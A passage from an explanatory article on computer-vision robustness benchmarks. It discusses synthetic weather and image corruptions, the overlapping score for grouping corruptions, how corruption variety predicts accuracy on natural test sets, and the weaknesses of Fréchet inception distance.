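It is unclear how much of that gain comes from the artificial weather. He and colleagues already had the clean versions of the same videos, but their main comparison doesn't include a copy of the model fine-tuned on them. The model may have improved because it learned how to answer this kind of question. On questions of medium difficulty, nearly all of the improvement came within the first 3,000 training questions, which would fit that explanation.

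Leaving the exact test corruptions out of training is only a partial safeguard, because Mintun and colleagues found that other training images can closely resemble them. A stricter approach is to hold out whole families of similar corruptions. For example, an engineer who trains with contrast changes could not treat the fog filter as unfamiliar.

### Choosing corruptions that predict better

To build such families, researchers need a way to tell which corruptions belong together. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, proposed measuring how far training on one corruption helps with another. For corruptions 1 and 2, the overlapping score is

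$$O_{1,2} = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_2^{(1)} - R_2^{(0)}}{R_2^{(2)} - R_2^{(0)}} + \frac{R_1^{(2)} - R_1^{(0)}}{R_1^{(1)} - R_1^{(0)}}\right)\right\}.$$

$R$ is a network's accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. The subscript is the corruption used in testing and the superscript is the one used in training, with 0 for ordinary training. Suppose the ratio on blurred images is 0.4 after ordinary training, 0.8 after training on blur, and 0.6 after training on noise. Noise training then gives half the benefit of blur training. If, on noisy images, blur training also gives half the benefit of noise training, the overlap is 0.5.

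In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021), the same researchers applied the score to 40 corruptions. A clustering program sorted the corruptions into six categories. Five roughly correspond to spatial changes, blur, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour, and the sixth is a mixture. Across 21 classifiers, the average correlation between robustness to one corruption and robustness to another was 0.67 when both came from the same category and 0.10 when they came from different categories.

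They then assembled thousands of small benchmarks at random and checked how well each one predicted the classifiers' loss of accuracy on natural test sets. The table gives average correlations.

| Corruptions in the benchmark | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Artistic versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, from two categories | 0.691 | 0.695 | 0.635 |
| 6, from six categories | 0.751 | 0.757 | 0.678 |
| 12, from four categories | 0.757 | 0.763 | 0.682 |
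| 12, from six categories | 0.777 | 0.789 | 0.697 |
| 18, from six categories | 0.785 | 0.796 | 0.707 |

The variety of corruptions matters more than the number. Six corruptions from six categories predicted almost as well as twelve from four. By this reasoning, the standard set of 15 is poorly balanced, because seven are noise or blur and those effects weigh heavily in the average.

These correlations are much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for ImageNetV2. One likely reason is that Laugros and colleagues use the plain drop in accuracy, without subtracting the drop that a model's clean accuracy would predict. The two studies also use different models. The natural tests again contain no separate weather conditions, so a different mixture might best predict performance in rain or fog.

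Corruptions that rank models similarly can still be worth keeping in a benchmark. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, keeps them because two corruptions can produce the same ranking through different failures that need different fixes. For a driving model, noise and blur might lower the score equally, but a better sensor would fix the noise and a shorter exposure would fix the blur.

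### Measuring the distance between sets of images

Comparing the images themselves would be quicker than testing dozens of models. The usual tool is Fréchet inception distance (FID), whose full formula is

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average features that the standard network extracts from each set, and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ describe how the features vary, individually and together. The trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal.

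FID measures every difference between the two sets of images, including those unrelated to weather. If the real rainy photographs come from another city or camera, the distance grows even when the artificial rain is perfect. FID also ignores labels, so a generated image that looks like a rainy street can count as realistic even if the car in its label has vanished. Its features come from a general-purpose classifier, which may respond more to a grey sky than to the faint outline of a pedestrian. These weaknesses probably help explain why FID could be used to rule out the worst of Assion and colleagues' 35 rendered sets but not to pick out the best.

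Mintun and colleagues' distance avoids one of these problems because it compares how the augmentation and the corruption change the same pictures. This is easy with a filter, but real weather would require a clear and a rainy photograph of exactly the same scene, and even ACDC's pairs show different traffic.

*CrowdCC* uses a simpler check. For rain and snow, it chose two appearance statistics each that distinguish real weather photographs from clear ones, then adjusted the artificial weather until each strength fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real images. This rules out rain far heavier or fainter than a camera would normally record. The paper states that the check covers only appearance, and that it remains untested whether models would rank the same way in real weather.
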